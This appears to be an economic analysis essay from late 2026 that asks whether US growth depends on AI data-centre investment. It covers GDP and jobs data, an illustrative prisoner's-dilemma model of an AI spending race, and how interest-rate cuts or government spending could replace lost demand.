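The economy was growing quickly just before the market fell. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth from July to September at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from its first estimate of 3.4 percent and from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. Faster investment growth was one of the main reasons for the improvement. Government spending also rose after falling in the second quarter.

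Some of the revision reflects better measurement of prices rather than more spending. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the upward revision to investment came mainly from new figures for software prices. If statisticians find that prices rose less than they had thought, they count the same spending as buying more software, which raises measured output. The Bureau will publish a third estimate on 23 December.

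The third quarter ended six days before share prices peaked, so these figures can't show the effect of the market fall. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an early forecast of 2.9 percent growth for the fourth quarter, which would be a clear slowdown but still faster than in the first half of the year. Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, hardly changed in October, before the worst of the market fall.

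Employment is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected it to gain 90,000. But unemployment also fell, from 4.1 to 4 percent, and companies had more vacancies in October than at any time in almost two and a half years. Jobs and unemployment could both fall because the workforce is shrinking, as more people retire and fewer immigrants arrive. Economists think the country now needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024.

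There is little sign that AI caused the job losses. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* breaks the figures down by industry. Employment hardly changed in construction and information, where a halt in data-centre building would probably appear first, and makers of semiconductors and other electronic components added 3,000 jobs. Couriers and messengers lost the most jobs, 22,000, after gaining 18,000 the month before.

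It is too early to conclude that the market fall did no harm. The government's survey covers the period around 12 November, about a week after the first steep fall and before the worst of the second. New claims for unemployment benefits are more up to date. They were at their lowest in more than 57 years in the last week of November, but the Thanksgiving holiday makes that week's figures unreliable. Companies also can't cancel a half-built data centre as quickly as investors can sell a share. If the fall reduces investment, the effect will probably appear during 2027.

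### Would slower progress stop the spending?

Companies buy chips both to develop new AI systems and to run the ones they have. If progress slowed, they would have less reason to buy chips for development, but customers could keep using existing systems, and more might start. Soto and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that even where many firms have adopted AI, most don't use it very much. A hospital that has only begun to use AI for its paperwork could expand that use for years without a better model.

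Most companies don't disclose how they divide spending between developing AI models and running them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and $2 billion on running its models for customers. If that ratio still held, a slowdown would remove a large part of OpenAI's demand for chips. But the number of customers has grown rapidly since, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft earn much of their AI revenue by renting computers to other businesses.

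In a hypothetical example, the industry spends $300 billion on development and $300 billion on running existing systems. If it halves its spending on development, the total falls from $600 billion to $450 billion. Spending on running existing systems would have to grow by half to make up the difference, which might take a year or two in a fast-growing market but much longer in a slow one.

If AI progress slowed, chips would stay useful for longer. Companies would need fewer replacements, but lenders might be more willing to fund data centres, because one that earns money for eight years instead of four is a safer investment. Many investors have bought AI shares because they expect future systems to do work that current ones can't. If they stopped expecting this, share prices would fall and some projects would lose their funding. Slower progress would therefore probably reduce spending from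 its current level, but substantial investment would continue.

The training pauses in 2026 didn't lead to an immediate collapse in spending. OpenAI halted some of its training in August and much more in late September, yet American investment grew faster in the third quarter than in the second. The evidence is weak, because companies order chips long before they use them and only a few developers slowed down.

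Slower progress might also reduce later growth. If better AI would make workers much more productive, a delay would leave people poorer than they could have been. So far, the gain is hard to find in national figures. Soto and colleagues found that industries more exposed to AI had somewhat faster productivity growth, but that trends in all industries had stayed about the same over time. They point out that earlier general-purpose technologies also took years to affect the figures. Even if the gains are coming, a society that gets them later has missed an opportunity, which is different from becoming unstable.

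### Does the spending need a race?

Companies invest when they expect a profit, and they can expect one without a race. Power companies, for example, build generating stations in regions where they have no competitors. Rivalry may still make AI companies invest more than they otherwise would. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that investing too little in AI was a much greater risk for the company than investing too much. In November 2026, CNA quoted the investor Todd Schoenberger as saying that the companies seemed to be trying to "one-up each other" on spending.

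A simple game shows how rivalry could have this effect. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $30 billion, and each can build a small data centre for $5 billion or a large one for $12 billion. If they build the same size, they split the market. If only one builds a large data centre, it wins $25 billion of the market with its better system, and the other company gets $5 billion.

| | Other company builds small | Other company builds large |
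|---|---|---|
| **Profit from building small** | $10 billion | $0 |
| **Profit from building large** | $13 billion | $3 billion |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies build a large data centre. Together they spend $24 billion and make a profit of $6 billion. If both had built small data centres, they would have spent $10 billion and made a profit of $20 billion. In this example the race adds $14 billion of spending, but the companies would still invest without it. The $14 billion comes out of their profits, which their owners could have spent or invested in something else.

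The real market may differ from this example in either direction. The example leaves out what customers gain if competition leads to better or cheaper systems. A company without rivals might also invest very little, because it could keep charging high prices for an old product. But competition to serve customers doesn't require a race to build the most powerful system. Airlines, for example, compete on price and service while flying aircraft that other companies designed.

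The market fall suggests that AI spending depends more on expected profit than on rivalry. CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose in November even though the companies were still competing with each other and the United States was still competing with China. Investors had begun to doubt that they would get their money back, and higher interest rates had raised the return they could earn elsewhere.

Private companies and their lenders provide most of the money for AI, so this part of the economy depends much less on national rivalry than an arms industry does. A government could change that by paying for AI itself, as it pays for weapons, and fear of China would help to justify the cost. At present the American government helps mainly in other ways. It has exempted many data-centre parts from tariffs, according to Axios, and Sacks, while he was an adviser, pushed for lighter regulation and faster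 construction.

### What could replace the demand

If AI investment fell sharply, the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, as it did when military spending fell in the early 1990s. Its main rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent after its October meeting, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), so it had room to cut by almost four percentage points. But in early December, economists expected it to raise rates at its next meeting because prices had risen by 3.8 percent in the year to October.

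That expectation weakens the claim that the economy needs AI spending. A central bank raises interest rates when it wants people and companies to spend less. If AI investment had fallen that autumn, the Federal Reserve would have had less reason to raise rates, and housing might have recovered some of the workers and loans it had lost.

But part of the inflation came from the war with Iran, which raised prices without any increase in demand. If prices kept rising for that reason while AI investment collapsed, the Federal Reserve would have to choose between fighting inflation and protecting jobs.

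The dot-com crash is the closest precedent. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq composite index lost more than three-quarters of its value, and many telecommunications companies that had borrowed to lay cables went bankrupt. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, and Congress cut taxes. Unemployment rose from about 4 percent at the end of 2000 to 6.3 percent in June 2003, then fell below 5 percent by the end of 2005. One would expect this pattern from an economy that had come to depend on a boom but could adjust to losing it.

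Military spending also rose during the recovery, so a defender of arms races could argue that it contributed. Low interest rates also helped inflate the housing bubble that burst before the 2008 financial crisis. But the government could have spent the military money on something else and regulated mortgage lenders more strictly.

Congress could also replace lost demand directly. Suppose AI investment is 4 percent of GDP and falls by half, and that half of the lost spending would have gone to imports. American producers would then lose sales worth 1 percent of GDP, or a little over $300 billion a year. The government would have to buy roughly that much from them to make up the loss, a large sum but much less than Congress's emergency spending in 2020 and 2021. Congress might not act on that scale again, because the government now has much more debt and pays higher interest on it.

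New spending doesn't help everyone who loses work. The builders and electricians who work on data centres could move to building housing or power lines fairly easily, but chip designers couldn't. Towns that host data centres will have to adjust in any case. Bove cites researchers at the Brookings Institution who found that the local benefits decline substantially once construction ends, because few people work in a finished data centre.

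Countries that make the equipment may depend on AI spending more than the United States does. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies, produce about 70 percent of the world's most common type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. They also make up about half the value of the South Korean stock market, which fell by 6 percent on 25 November. The imports that make AI's contribution to American growth look smaller are exports for South Korea and Taiwan. If AI spending fell, Federal Reserve interest rate cuts and American public works would do much less to replace the lost orders in those countries.

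Debt is the biggest danger for the United States. If many data-centre companies defaulted together, the banks, insurers and pension funds that had lent to them could lose enough to stop lending to healthy businesses too, as banks did in 2008. Nobody outside those institutions knows exactly how large the losses would be, and lower interest rates do little for a company that lenders expect to fail. If companies know about a slowdown in advance, they can finish current projects and borrow less for the next ones. That is harder for companies borrowing heavily to stay ahead of each other, so the race itself may make a sudden stop more likely.
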